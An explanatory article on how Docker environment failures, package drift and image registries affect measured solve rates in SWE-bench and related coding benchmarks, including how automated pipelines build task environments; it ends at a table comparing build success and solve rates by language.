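# Docker environment failures in SWE-bench-style evaluations and their effect on measured solve rates

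## How a repository task is built, run and scored

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI systems that write software. Each task gives the system a real code repository and a bug report or feature request from its users, and the system has to fix the bug or add the feature. The system succeeds if its code passes tests it has not seen. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) introduced the format with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Later benchmarks have extended it to other projects and programming languages.

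The tests run inside Docker containers, which package a program with the system files, libraries and settings it needs so that it should behave the same on any machine. Some containers fail to build, some crash mid-run, and some contain a library version that makes even a correct fix fail its tests. These are *environment failures*, which are caused by the container, the machine or the testing program rather than the model's code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists the difficulty of setting up environments reliably as one of three weaknesses of the original benchmark, since a correct fix can be marked as a failure when the setup goes wrong.

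### One instance: a Django bug

Each task is called an *instance*. The instance `django__django-13371` comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites, and 13371 is the number of a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review and then merge.

The example starts with a ticket in Django's bug tracker, *django.db.models.query.Row is not pickleable*. Django can return database rows as named tuples, which are small records with named fields. Yelnik reported that Python's `pickle` module, which turns objects into bytes for storage, raised an error on these rows, so a caching package could not handle queries that returned them. Pickle records an object's class by name. Django created the class `Row` on the fly, so pickle could not find a class of that name in Django's module.

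The model gets the text of that ticket and the repository at its *starting commit*, the saved state of the code just before the developers merged their fix. The developers' fix is the *reference patch*, often called the gold patch. Here it is part of the Django commit *Fixed #31843 -- Fixed pickling named values from QuerySet.values_list()*. The patch moves the code that creates the class into a helper module and adds a method that lets pickle rebuild a row from its column names and values. The same commit adds a test, `test_named_values_pickle`, which fetches a row, pickles it, restores it and checks that the restored row equals the original. The whole commit adds 26 lines and removes 11 across four files.

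According to SWE-bench's documentation, each record in the dataset has separate fields for the reference patch and the test changes, along with the issue text, the starting commit and two lists of tests. *Fail-to-pass tests*, such as the new pickling test, fail at the starting commit and pass once the fix is in. *Pass-to-pass tests* pass both before and after, and guard against a fix that breaks something else. Django's older tests of the same query function are likely examples. The model sees none of these tests, and its patch can differ from the developers' as long as the rows survive pickling and the rest still works.

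To produce these instances, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed test files, and ran the tests with and without each fix. They discarded a candidate if no test went from failing to passing, or if installation or execution raised an error. So each of the 2,294 instances had a working environment at least once, on the machines they used in 2023, but may no longer have one.

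### Images, layers and the three-stage build

An *image* is a stored file system with the repository and its dependencies installed. A *container* is a running copy of an image. Docker builds an image from a list of instructions, and each instruction that changes files adds a layer on top of the previous ones. Images that begin with the same instructions can share the lower layers, so Docker stores those once. According to the software company LogicStar, each container gets its own thin writable layer on top of the image when it starts. Edits are saved in that layer and don't change the image, so two containers from the same image begin in the same state.

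SWE-bench builds its images in three stages, and the research organisation Epoch AI has published the scripts for the Django instance:

- The *base image* holds Ubuntu 22.04, a set of system packages and Miniconda, a tool for installing particular versions of Python and its libraries.
- The *environment image* adds Python 3.6 and the libraries that Django needed at the time. Many instances share one of these: Django's 850 instances rest on 12 environment images, and the full benchmark needs about 60.
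- The *instance image* copies in the Django repository with its history, resets it to the starting commit, cuts the link to the online original and installs Django itself.

Splitting the build into stages saves time and disk space because only the last stage differs from one instance to the next. It also means that a fault in an environment image affects every instance built on it. Django averages about 70 instances per environment image.

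In SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024), the *harness* (the program that starts containers, applies patches, runs tests and computes the score) built all three stages on the user's own machine. The current version uses prebuilt images and downloads any that are missing. This change matters because the same build scripts can produce different images on different dates.

### The agent's container and the grader's container

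A repository task uses a container twice, first as the agent's workspace. An agent is a model inside a *scaffold*, the prompts, tools and control loop through which it reads files, runs commands and tests its own changes. In 2023 this phase needed no container, because models received the issue and some source files as text and wrote a patch in one step. Today's agents run code at every step, and evaluators set different conditions for them. In its *SWE-bench Verified* runs, Epoch AI gives the container no network access and deletes all repository history later than the issue, because that history contains the human solution. Vals AI, a testing firm, gives every model in its *SWE-bench Verified* ranking one tool, a command line, through a deliberately small scaffold named mini-SWE-agent.

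Once the agent stops, the scaffold saves its work as a patch, a text file of lines to add and remove. Grading then begins in a fresh container. Only the patch is carried over, so any library the agent installed or database server it started is left behind.

A broken environment therefore has different effects in the two phases. If the agent's container is faulty, the agent cannot run the code it is editing, or uses its budget on repairs. It may still write a correct patch from reading the code alone, and that patch can still pass. If the grading container is faulty, even a correct patch fails. Grading faults are easier to look for, because the evaluator can run the reference patch through the harness in place of a model's patch and see whether it passes. This check, called a *reference replay*, needs only one changed option in SWE-bench's own command. There is no check this simple for the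 agent's phase, where a poor result may be due to the model or the container.

### From patch to verdict

SWE-bench's *Harness API*, the documentation of the current code, sets out the order of a grading run.

1. **Start the container.** The harness looks for the instance's image on the machine, tries to download it if it is not there, and starts a container from it. Without an image the run ends here in an error.
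2. **Apply the patch.** It copies the model's patch into the container and tries up to four commands for applying it, restoring the original code between attempts. If none works, the run ends.
3. **Run the tests.** A script runs the project's test command with the hidden tests in place, under a time limit. Whatever the tests print goes into a log file.
4. **Parse the log.** A parser for the project's test framework turns that text into a list of test names, each with a status such as passed, failed, skipped or error.
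5. **Grade.** The harness compares this list with the instance's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists.
6. **Report.** It writes the verdict to a file and removes the container. After the last instance it adds up the totals.

The harness scores each instance from the text of the log. For most projects, a required test missing from the log counts as failed, whatever the reason. If the log shows a timeout or contains no recognisable results, the harness marks the instance unsolved without comparing tests.

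An instance counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass test passes and every pass-to-pass test still passes. The code labels a result a partial success if some but not all fail-to-pass tests pass and all pass-to-pass tests still pass, but this adds nothing to the score. A pass-to-pass test that the framework skips does not count against the instance, while a skipped fail-to-pass test counts as a failure.

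This rule makes an instance sensitive to its environment. In the original benchmark, an instance has 121 tests on average, about nine of which are fail-to-pass, and the largest instance has 9,459 tests. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 121 tests independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the patch. A correct patch would then fail about 11% of the time (1 − 0.999<sup>121</sup>). Real faults are less evenly spread, and most tests never fail this way. But a single *flaky test*, one whose result changes between runs of the same code, can cause a solved instance to be scored as unsolved.

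The *solve rate* is the number of solved instances divided by the total number of instances. An instance whose container crashed counts as a failure. Some evaluators exclude such instances and report a *subset score* over the rest, rather than a *full-set score* over the whole benchmark.

### The benchmarks and where scores stand

Four sets of instances come up again and again. The last column gives the weight of one instance in the final percentage.

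| Benchmark | Instances | What it contains | One instance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | Issues from 12 Python projects | 0.04 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | An easier subset for quick runs | 0.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | A subset that software developers screened | 0.20 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 731 | Larger changes from 11 projects in several languages | 0.14 |

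OpenAI made Verified with SWE-bench's authors in 2024. It hired 93 developers to review 1,699 instances, with three developers judging whether each issue's text was clear enough and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. More than two thirds of the instances were filtered out. Neither question concerned the containers, so the "Verified" label mainly covers the wording and the tests. The same collaboration addressed the containers separately by writing the Docker harness.

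*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor to SWE-bench with 1,865 instances. The team published 731 of them and holds back the rest, including 276 from the private code of start-up companies. The average reference patch is 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench. Engineers built the environments by hand, and the team ran each one several times with the reference solution, dropping any instance that did not pass every time.

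Scores have risen quickly. In 2023 the best model in the retrieval setting, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the full benchmark. In August 2024 OpenAI measured 33.2% on Verified for GPT-4o. By 1 September 2026 Claude Opus 5 ranked first on Vals AI's Verified list with 97.00%, and the firm has stopped running the benchmark on new models because it no longer separates them well. In autumn 2025 Deng and colleagues reported a best result of 43.6% on SWE-bench Pro, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. That result is an early baseline and no longer shows how well the best models do, since the same model, in its thinking mode, scores 70.00% on Vals AI's Verified list, 27 points behind the leader.

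All these percentages measure a model and its scaffold together. Vals AI lists GPT 5.5 at 82.60% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.40% with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a difference of 31 instances out of 500.

The gaps between the top models are far smaller. Claude Opus 5 solved 485 of the 500 instances, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved 482, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 481. The top seven models are all within ten instances of one another. All seven solved the three tasks that reviewers thought would take a developer over four hours, but all seven also failed a few of the 194 tasks that should take under fifteen minutes. Some of those failures may be the models' mistakes and others may come from bad tests or containers, but a solve rate doesn't distinguish between them.

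An instance that no model can pass lowers every full-set score by the same 0.2 points, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking can change when a fault affects one run but not another, or when one evaluator drops an instance that another keeps. Scores at the top of Verified are close enough that if four grading containers had crashed on instances Claude Opus 5 solved, it would have finished with 481 solved, one fewer than DeepSeek's model.

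## Why images fail to build or change between builds

A *Dockerfile* is a text file of instructions for building an image. Many of these instructions download something, such as an operating system, a version of Python or a library, and Docker stores in the image whatever it receives at build time. The finished image doesn't change, but building from the same Dockerfile a year later may fetch newer libraries and produce a different image, or fail because a download is no longer available.

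For *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) reran 5,298 builds from public GitHub projects that had succeeded between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, only 3,836 (72%) still produced an image. They could compare the old and new packages in 1,096 cases, and in half of these at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. Only 70 images had every package at its original version. Most of the changes were small, and in half of the images less than 3% of the packages differed in the first two parts of their version number. These were ordinary software projects, so the rates don't carry over directly to SWE-bench, whose maintainers repair builds that break.

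### What the Django build leaves open

The build scripts for `django__django-13371`, which Epoch AI has published, fix some things exactly and leave others to the date of the build.

| Build step | What it fixes | What can differ later |
|---|---|---|
| Start from `ubuntu:22.04` | The Ubuntu release | Updates within that release |
| Install system packages | Their names | Their versions |
| Download Miniconda `py311_23.11.0-2` | The exact installer | Nothing, as long as the file stays online |
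| Create an environment with `python=3.6` | The Python series | The pip version installed with it |
| Install `asgiref >= 3.3.2` and other libraries | A minimum version | Any newer version |
| Reset Django to its starting commit | The exact code | Nothing |

Django uses the asgiref library to handle several web requests at once. The line `asgiref >= 3.3.2` sets a minimum version but no maximum, so pip, Python's package installer, normally installs the newest release it can use. Pip skips releases marked as requiring a newer Python, so in a Python 3.6 environment, each library stops changing once its project drops support for 3.6. Instances on more recent Python versions can still pick up new releases.

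Users of the benchmark have repeatedly encountered this problem. Ecosyste.ms' *princeton-nlp/SWE-bench issues and pull requests*, an index of reports filed on GitHub, lists several examples from 2024. One concerned Xarray instances and an updated version of the data library pandas. In another, a user pointed out that the Sphinx instances did not pin the version of the templating library Jinja2 and proposed keeping it below 3.1.

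Researchers also use "drift" for the reverse problem, in which the code changes and the Dockerfile does not. *Taming the Drift* (2026) describes a project whose developers raised the required Go version to 1.23.0 while the Dockerfile still started from Go 1.21.4. The build stopped at the command that downloads Go libraries, but the line that needed changing was the earlier one that set the Go version. A SWE-bench instance stays at one commit, so its code can't drift in this way, but its build errors can be just as misleading about where the fault lies.

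### Withdrawn packages

PyPI, Python's public package index, lets a project withdraw, or *yank*, a release. The file stays on the server, but pip skips it unless the user requests that exact version. An open-ended requirement can therefore start failing after a release is yanked, while an exact one keeps working.

In the summer of 2024, the withdrawal of `types-pkg-resources`, a type-stub package, caused failures on the instances from sqlfluff, a SQL linter, and led to a pull request to pin the package. According to Ecosyste.ms, a related package, `types-setuptools`, caused similar failures about two months later, and the first fix for it had to be corrected. Sqlfluff is in SWE-bench's development set, so these failures did not affect scores on the main benchmark's 2,294 instances. The main benchmark could fail in the same way if a package it downloads at build time were withdrawn.

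Base images can disappear too, though this seems to be rarer. Malka and colleagues could attribute only 43 of their 1,462 failed builds to a missing base image.

### System upgrades during the build

The script for `matplotlib__matplotlib-23913`, an instance from the Python plotting library Matplotlib, runs `apt-get upgrade`, which replaces the installed system packages with the newest versions in Ubuntu's archive. The script then installs image and video tools and a large collection of TeX typesetting software without specifying their versions.

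The problem was worse because the upgrade ran in the instance stage, separately for each Matplotlib instance. By default, the 2024 harness kept the base and environment images on disk but deleted the instance images after each run. Someone who ran the benchmark in July and again in October could test the same Matplotlib code against two sets of system packages, even on the same computer with the same harness version. Matplotlib is especially vulnerable because many of its tests compare a drawn figure with a stored picture, and a new font or drawing library can change the figure.

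In spring 2024, Carlos Jimenez, the first author of SWE-bench, opened an issue titled "Remove `pre_install` from install specs". The `pre_install` setting holds this command, which was still there when Epoch AI examined the scripts in 2025. In the meantime, one user had reported a Matplotlib instance that failed at this step, and others had reported Matplotlib images that would not build.

### Old Python and old pip

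The oldest SWE-bench instances date from around 2015 and need the Python of that time. This requirement caused some builds to fail when Epoch AI tried to make the images smaller. Pip normally keeps a copy of what it downloads, which wastes space in an image, and current documentation says to turn this off by setting `PIP_NO_CACHE_DIR` to 1. The setting worked on the few images that Epoch AI's engineer tried first, but in the full rebuild, some images failed with an error about joining a file path to a number.

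The base image contained a recent pip, which should have accepted the setting. But the environment stage uses conda, which installs a pip to match each Python version. For Django 5470, an instance from 2015, that means Python 3.5 and pip 10. Versions of pip before 19 treated the value 1 as part of a folder path and crashed. Setting the variable to 0 turned the cache off in those versions, and later versions kept this behaviour so that existing scripts would keep working. Epoch AI therefore set it to 0 for every image, the opposite of what the documentation recommends.

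Pinning an exact version also keeps its defects. SWE-bench's base image installs Miniconda 23.11.0. In 2024 a user reported excessive memory use in conda 23.11.0, and the report is labeled "wontfix".

### Processor architecture and disk space

An image contains compiled programs, which run only on the type of processor they were compiled for. Most servers use x86_64 processors, while recent Macs and some cloud machines use arm64. SWE-bench described its arm64 support as experimental in June 2024 and still does in *swebench 5.0.2* (2026).

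The same page offers a workaround for Macs and other ARM machines, which is to leave the name of the image source empty so that the harness builds the images locally instead of downloading them. This avoids the processor mismatch but brings back all the problems of a fresh build. The build installs whichever library versions are current that day, and many old libraries have no prebuilt release for ARM processors.

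Builds can also fail because Docker runs out of disk space. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* recommends at least 120 GB of free space, but Docker Desktop, the usual way to run Docker on a Mac or Windows PC, gives containers a virtual disk that can be much smaller. Future AGI's *SWE-bench Evaluation Harness*, a troubleshooting guide from a company that sells evaluation software, attributes one reported failure to this smaller disk. The run stopped with "no space left on device" while building environment images.

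A larger disk permanently fixes builds that run out of space, and retrying fixes some other failures. According to Future AGI, the log of one failed environment build from early 2025 showed both a download timeout and a dependency that pip could not resolve. Repeating the build may get past the timeout, but the dependency problem will probably recur until someone changes the requirements.

### From conda environments to Docker

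The first harness, in 2023, used conda for the Python libraries and the user's own machine for everything else, without Docker. By the end of March 2024, some of its configurations needed rechecking, so SWE-bench's *Changelog* warns against using versions 0.6.9 to 0.6.9.2 and refers to a bug report of 5 April 2024. Version 1.1.0, dated 15 April, set explicit package versions for the projects in the test and development sets.

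Pinning helped, but installations kept failing. On 30 April, a user reported on SWE-bench's GitHub issues page that an environment had been lost during a `pip install`. A month later, another user reported failed installations on Astropy instances. The SWE-bench project concluded that conda environments were "underspecified" because results still varied with the platform and the user's settings.

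Version 2.0.0 of the SWE-bench harness, released on 27 June 2024, moved the tests into Docker containers. With the new harness, the reference solutions passed consistently on 2,289 of the 2,294 instances (99.78%) and on all 300 instances of SWE-bench Lite. The remaining five could lower a model's solve rate on the full benchmark by at most 0.22 percentage points.

That result applies to the images SWE-bench tested in June 2024. Users still had to build their own, and the April pinning was only partial. Django's requirements still specified only minimum versions, and a Matplotlib configuration that Epoch AI printed in 2025 lists the test program `pytest` without a version. Ecosyste.ms' *swe-bench/SWE-bench issues and pull requests*, a later copy of the index, lists user reports from around January 2025 of failed builds of the base image, the environment images, the Matplotlib images and an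 Astropy instance.

The cause isn't always clear from the titles of these reports, and some of the failures may have been local to one machine. How much a failure can lower the score depends on which image fails. A failed instance image removes one instance, or 0.04 percentage points of the full benchmark. A failed environment image for Django removes about 70 instances on average, or roughly three points. If the base image fails, no instances can run.

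### Epoch AI's registry

In 2025, Epoch AI published a SWE-bench *registry*, a server from which evaluators can download finished images instead of building their own. Epoch AI built 2,290 of the 2,294 images for x86_64, including all 500 for SWE-bench Verified. It also offers 1,819 images for arm64 but has not tested them. Code published on GitHub for downloading the images includes a warning that some arm64 images may be missing or may not work.

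Outright build failure was rare on x86_64 in 2025. With 2,290 images built, only four were missing, or 0.17% of the benchmark, whereas 28% of builds failed for Malka and colleagues. Regular repairs by SWE-bench's maintainers are one likely reason for the difference. The 2,290 can't be compared with the 2,289 from June 2024, which is a count of instances whose reference patch passed, because an image can build and still fail its tests.

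Epoch AI also reduced the total size of the images from 684 GiB to 67 GiB, and the size of the Verified set from 189 GiB to 30 GiB. SWE-bench had put the full set at about 2,000 GB. Most of the reduction came from moving work to an earlier stage, where many instances can share the result:

- **Repository history.** The original scripts downloaded Django's entire history again for each instance. Moving the download to the environment stage cut the top layer of `django__django-13371` from 330 MB to 40 MB.
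- **System packages.** Moving Matplotlib's upgrade and installation commands to the environment stage cut the top layer of a Matplotlib instance from 1,900 MB to 110 MB. It also means that instances with the same environment image now share a single system upgrade.
- **Pip's cache.** Turning it off removed leftover downloads, at the cost of the detour through old pip versions.

With these images, Epoch AI could run all of SWE-bench Verified in 62 to 73 minutes for many major models on a single 32-core machine.

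Image size matters because slow downloads push people back towards building their own images. In September 2025, LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* reported that using Verified otherwise meant building 500 environments from scratch or downloading more than 100 GiB from Docker Hub, the main public registry. Docker Hub limited users without an account to 100 images every six hours, so the downloads could take 30 hours. LogicStar stored each instance as the difference from the previous commit of the same project and compressed the set into a 5 GiB archive.

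### What a prebuilt image freezes

Downloading a prebuilt image avoids all the package downloads described above. Everyone who uses the image gets the libraries that were current when one team built it, even if PyPI later withdraws them. Any mistake in the image also remains until someone rebuilds it.

The same image name can refer to different images over time. Docker users usually refer to an image by a name and a *tag*, a label such as `latest`, which the owner of the registry can move to a new image at any time. Epoch AI released its images with only the `latest` tag, and Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made benchmarks hosted by the UK government, downloads them by that tag by default. The official images on Docker Hub also have a `latest` tag, as an example in AISBench's *SWEbench User Guide* shows. If the owner replaces an image, new users get the replacement, while a machine that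 already holds the old copy may go on using it, and both would record the same image name.

The alternative is a *digest*, a long code that Docker calculates from an image's contents. A digest always refers to the same image, so two evaluators with matching digests used the same one. It is less useful for checking whether a rebuild was faithful, because harmless differences change it too. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, built the Dockerfiles of 1,123 GitHub projects twice in a row, and only 30 gave the same digest both times. Every pair he examined in detail differed in timestamps or similar file data, and many also differed in system logs or caches. A changed digest therefore doesn't show whether any library changed.

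A digest does not help if the image is no longer available. Malka and colleagues found the original storage location of 3,620 images from 2023 but could retrieve only 1,541 of them. A SWE-bench user also got an error on one instance because its image was missing from the registry.

Some of the software a test run uses is not in the image. A container uses the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, and the test command can install more software after the container starts. In 2024, the testing tool tox did this for the Sphinx instances by creating a new Python environment during grading. SWE-bench stopped this in version 2.0.4, but until then even an unchanged image could have run its tests with newly downloaded libraries.

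### One benchmark name, several environments

SWE-bench published 51 releases of its harness between version 2.0.0 in June 2024 and version 5.0.2 on 18 August 2026, not counting one development build. Many probably changed nothing about how an instance runs, but others changed the environment directly. For version 2.0.0, SWE-bench lists changes to the installation instructions for various projects and "significant modifications" to the evaluation logic.

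Changes in the later versions are harder to trace. In spring 2025, when the newest release was 3.0.15, the changelog on the *Swebench* page of Safety CLI, a Python package tracker, still ended at version 2.0.12 from July 2024. The release dates and successive copies of the project's introduction give part of the history.

Version 3 came out on 13 January 2025, the day SWE-bench announced that the harness could run SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of tasks whose issues include pictures. The code now lists JavaScript projects such as Chart.js and ESLint, which need different tools from the original Python projects. A pull request from around the same time, "Docker build updates for repos", suggests that the build instructions also changed.

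**Version 4** followed on 7 May 2025. The project's introduction from March, which Ecosyste.ms' *SWE-bench [Multimodal]* preserves, does not mention ready-made images, but by September LogicStar was describing downloads from Docker Hub as a standard option. The move from local builds to downloads therefore became visible around version 4, though it may have begun in a smaller release. This was probably the most important change for reproducibility since the adoption of Docker, because users of the same harness no longer had to build their own images.

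Version 5 of the SWE-bench harness came out on 17 August 2026, with two more releases the next day. According to SWE-bench, this version has a shorter set of commands, including one that checks whether the registry has a benchmark's images and one that regrades saved logs without starting containers. The harness now covers SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends the tasks to other programming languages. It downloads x86_64 images by default, and the old commands still work.

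Evaluators adopt new versions at different times. In 2026 Epoch AI was still running Verified on images built from the specifications in version 2.1.0, released in October 2024. Epoch removes the later repository history only when a container starts, so the files an agent sees differ slightly from those in the stored image. An evaluator using version 5.0.2 with the default images would report a score under the same name, "SWE-bench Verified".

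SWE-bench says that on its leaderboard, the release number beside a result from the standard setup is the version of mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold. An image could change without changing that number, so readers cannot use it to tell which environment a model ran in.

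## What automatic environment building leaves out of new benchmarks

Researchers assembling a benchmark discard candidate tasks whose containers fail to build, so these failures don't lower any model's score the way they do in a published benchmark.

This earlier stage removes far more tasks. Epoch AI failed to build only four of SWE-bench's 2,294 images. In *SWE-rebench V2*, by Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), an AI agent tried to set up 21,692 repositories for a new collection of tasks and succeeded with about one in five.

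SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro are limited to 12 and 41 repositories because people configured the projects by hand. Agents can try to configure thousands of repositories, but they give up on most.

### From pull request to instance

OpenSWE is a set of 45,320 Python tasks for training coding models, and Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, describe how they built it. Their pipeline is fairly typical:

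1. Choose a pull request. It must come from a repository with at least five GitHub stars, have a linked issue with a description, and change more than test files.
2. Read the repository. An agent looks for installation and test instructions in the README, the dependency lists and the settings for the project's automated tests.
3. Write a Dockerfile. Another agent starts from a prepared image with a suitable Python version and adds the dependencies. The code comes from a local copy, so the build doesn't depend on GitHub being reachable.
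4. Write a test script. It runs the tests related to the issue, and the agent may add tests of its own.
5. Run the script on both versions of the code. It must fail when only the new tests are in place and pass once the reference patch is added.
6. Repair, keep or discard. If a run goes wrong, an agent reads the logs and sends the Dockerfile or script back for correction. It can also declare the environment unsolvable, for example because two dependencies conflict, and the pipeline then abandons the task.

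Tasks are abandoned based on a language model's diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis can remove a task that a person could have made to work.

The team processed about 572,000 pull requests on 64 machines in roughly two weeks, and building the environments cost $891,000. To filter by difficulty, they had a model attempt each task four times and kept the successful attempts from tasks it solved once or twice. About 9,000 environments remained. This filter makes sense for training but would be a poor way to choose a benchmark, because it drops every task that scores zero out of four, and a very hard task can score zero just as a broken one can.

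### Where automatic builds fail

*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested environment building separately from bug fixing. Its 334 issues came from 40 repositories in nine programming languages. Each repository had between 1,000 and 1,500 stars and was no larger than 100 MB. An agent received the repository, the issue and the reference patch, and had to produce a Dockerfile and a test script. It succeeded if the tests failed without the patch and passed with it.

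DeepSeek-v3.1, the best of ten models, succeeded on 37.72% of the tasks using SWE-Builder, a framework in which four agents divide the work and retry after a failure. The table shows how attempts with SWE-Builder ended, averaged over the models.

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| The Docker image did not build | 36.09% |
| The test script was missing or could not run | 18.12% |
| The tests passed even without the fix | 12.70% |
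| The image built but lacked something the tests needed | 2.63% |
| Success | about 30.5% |

The 2.63% figure covers only missing dependencies discovered after the agent had submitted its work, so it does not mean that nearly every image that builds is usable. About 64% of attempts got past the Docker build, and fewer than half of those produced a valid task. Stronger models wrote better test scripts but made little progress on the build errors.

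All ten models date from 2025, and several teams have since reported better results. In *DOCKSMITH*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model on records of successful Docker builds. This raised the model's success rate on the same benchmark from 19.46% to 39.72%, slightly above the earlier best.

In October, *Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reported gains of 6.4 to 12.0 percentage points over the strongest competing method, depending on the model. Its system, SpecBuild, tries several setups in parallel and prepares repairs for commands it predicts will fail. On the database project frostdb, an ordinary agent took 19.3 minutes to discover that its image lacked the Go language tools, and 28.5 minutes in total. SpecBuild had the repair ready before the failure appeared and finished in 11.4 minutes.

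The highest success rates come from studies that use easier criteria. In *EnvAgent* (2026), a system for scientific software produced images that built and ran for 66.7% to 90.7% of 54 repositories, compared with 37.0% to 51.9% for two other methods. An image that runs may still fail the project's tests. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) reports success on 162 of 200 Python repositories, but it counted a success when the test program could load and list the tests. An environment can meet this criterion even if it lacks a database that the tests need when they run.

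### How many candidates survive

Some teams publish the number of candidates at each stage. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) started with about 450,000 Python pull requests and had 153,400 left after checking for linked issues, tests and a reasonable number of changed files, all before trying to build environments. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives separate counts for bug fixes that need information from other repositories, fixes in scientific software, and migrations to a new version of a dependency.

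| Collection | Candidates before building | After building and test checks | Share kept | After later filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 153,400 | 21,336 | 14% | 21,336 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 583,809 | 41,349 | 7% | 32,079 |
| OpenSWE | 572,114 | 45,320 | 8% | about 9,000 |
| BeyondSWE, other repositories | about 3,000 | about 800 | 27% | 200 |
| BeyondSWE, scientific software | about 800 | about 200 | 25% | 72 |
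| BeyondSWE, migrations | about 7,000 | about 1,000 | 14% | 178 |

These shares are lower than the build success rates because a candidate also drops out if none of its tests changes from failing to passing. For SWE-rebench V2, the repository count gives a better idea of the losses from setup alone. Of 21,692 repositories, 4,006 (18%) yielded at least one valid task.

Many of the repositories left out could probably have been installed. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues tested their setup method on 103 tasks from existing benchmarks, each from a different repository. Every task had a manual setup that the team had confirmed to work, so a perfect agent would have scored 100%. The best agent matched the expected fail-to-pass tests on 27.1% of tasks in a single attempt, and on 62.7% in at least one of ten attempts. A simpler method, which followed fixed steps instead of exploring the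 repository, rose only from 12.1% with one attempt to 15.7% with ten.

The team nevertheless allowed only one attempt per repository in the full run, to get the most tasks for the money. Each attempt cost about nine cents in model usage, for a total of roughly $1,900. Ten attempts per repository would have cost about $19,000 at the same rate, plus the computing time to validate the extra tasks. Whether a repository enters the collection therefore depends partly on the builder's budget.

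### What the pipelines check

Once an image builds, the pipelines differ in what they require before keeping a task.

Deng and colleagues report that, after the repeated runs with the reference patch, reviewers for SWE-bench Pro removed fail-to-pass tests that were too broad or unrelated to the task. The reviewers also dropped any problem left without suitable tests.

Chen, Meng and colleagues ran the relevant tests five times for each BeyondSWE image and discarded tasks whose results varied. The SWE-rebench V2 team ran each task three times, which removed 970 (3%) of the 33,049 tasks that had reached that stage. Flaky tests thus excluded far fewer tasks than failed setups did.

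SWE-rebench V2's agent works out the installation once per repository, using the code from the most recent candidate task, and the pipeline applies the same instructions to all the older tasks. A project that changed its build system in 2022 may therefore keep its recent tasks and lose the ones from before the change. The original SWE-rebench worked out a separate setup for each minor version of a project, such as 1.2 or 1.3, and saved the exact library versions after a successful installation.

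An environment that passes validation on one team's machines can fail on another's. When Fu, Wu and colleagues reused SWE-rebench, they dropped the environments where the reference patch failed on their own systems, which left about 18,800 of the original 21,300.

Repeated runs can't detect a fault that occurs every time. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu et al., October 2026) points out that many pipelines use the same environment recipe before and after the reference patch, even though the patch may change what the project needs. Suppose a fix calls a function that a library introduced in version 2.0 and raises the project's minimum version to match. In a container with version 1.9, the correct fix fails on every run, so the pipeline discards a valid task.

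Their own pipeline first builds a base image from the starting commit. From this image it prepares two environments, one for the code with only the new tests and one for the code with the tests and the reference patch, rereading the project's requirements for each. It saves both environments and runs each three times in new containers without reinstalling anything. The team built 4,869 tasks this way.

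The criticism doesn't apply equally to all earlier work. As Chen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge, some SWE-bench configurations reinstall the project after patching, and SWE-bench-Live, a regularly updated benchmark, rebuilds both versions. They compare how the pipelines work but don't count the tasks each one lost. BeyondSWE's migration tasks avoid the problem by installing the new dependency from the start, so the agent has to adapt old code to it.

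Separate environments also complicate grading. The second environment suits the developers' patch, but a model's fix might not need a new library version, or might need a different library.

### Which repositories drop out

Some benchmarks filter repositories before building anything. *SWE-Next* (2026) accepts only Python repositories that fit in a reproducible image, have a stable test command and run within ordinary time limits. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) requires more than 500 stars and an existing configuration for automated builds or tests, so its projects already come with machine-readable instructions.

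The build then leaves out some kinds of project more than others. In *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, 16 of the 38 failures ran out of time or turns, mostly on machine-learning projects and projects that need several services. SWE-rebench V2 includes only software that fits in one container, which leaves out many systems with separate databases or message queues.

The strength of this selection depends on the builder. Fu, Liu and colleagues labelled 20% of their tasks "Easy" because a few standard installation commands were enough. SWE-Builder succeeded on 39.10% of the easy tasks and 28.40% of the hard ones. For RepoLaunch, a single-agent framework, the rates were 21.71% and 5.31%. Easy tasks would therefore have made up about 26% of a benchmark built from these candidates with SWE-Builder, and 51% of one built with RepoLaunch.

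Although automatic building can miss the projects that are hardest to install, it can still cover a much broader range of projects than hand-built benchmarks such as SWE-bench. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) introduces two benchmarks. One consists of applications, while SWE-bench has only libraries. The other draws on less popular repositories, with a median of 365 stars compared with 16,000 for SWE-bench.

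### Effects on solve rates and rankings

Leaving out projects that are hard to install does not necessarily make published solve rates too high. Projects that are easy to install may have clearer code and better tests, which could make their bugs easier to fix. But a project can be hard to install just because it needs one old compiler, and its bugs may be quite ordinary.

The available figures by programming language don't support the simple assumption. The table compares average build success in Multi-Docker-Eval with the share of SWE-rebench V2 tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved.

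| Language | Build success, average of ten models | Solve rate, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 54.5% | 15.0% |
| JavaScript | 41.4% | 26.7% |
| Python | 37.0% | 36.1% |
| Rust | 15.9% | 28.9% |

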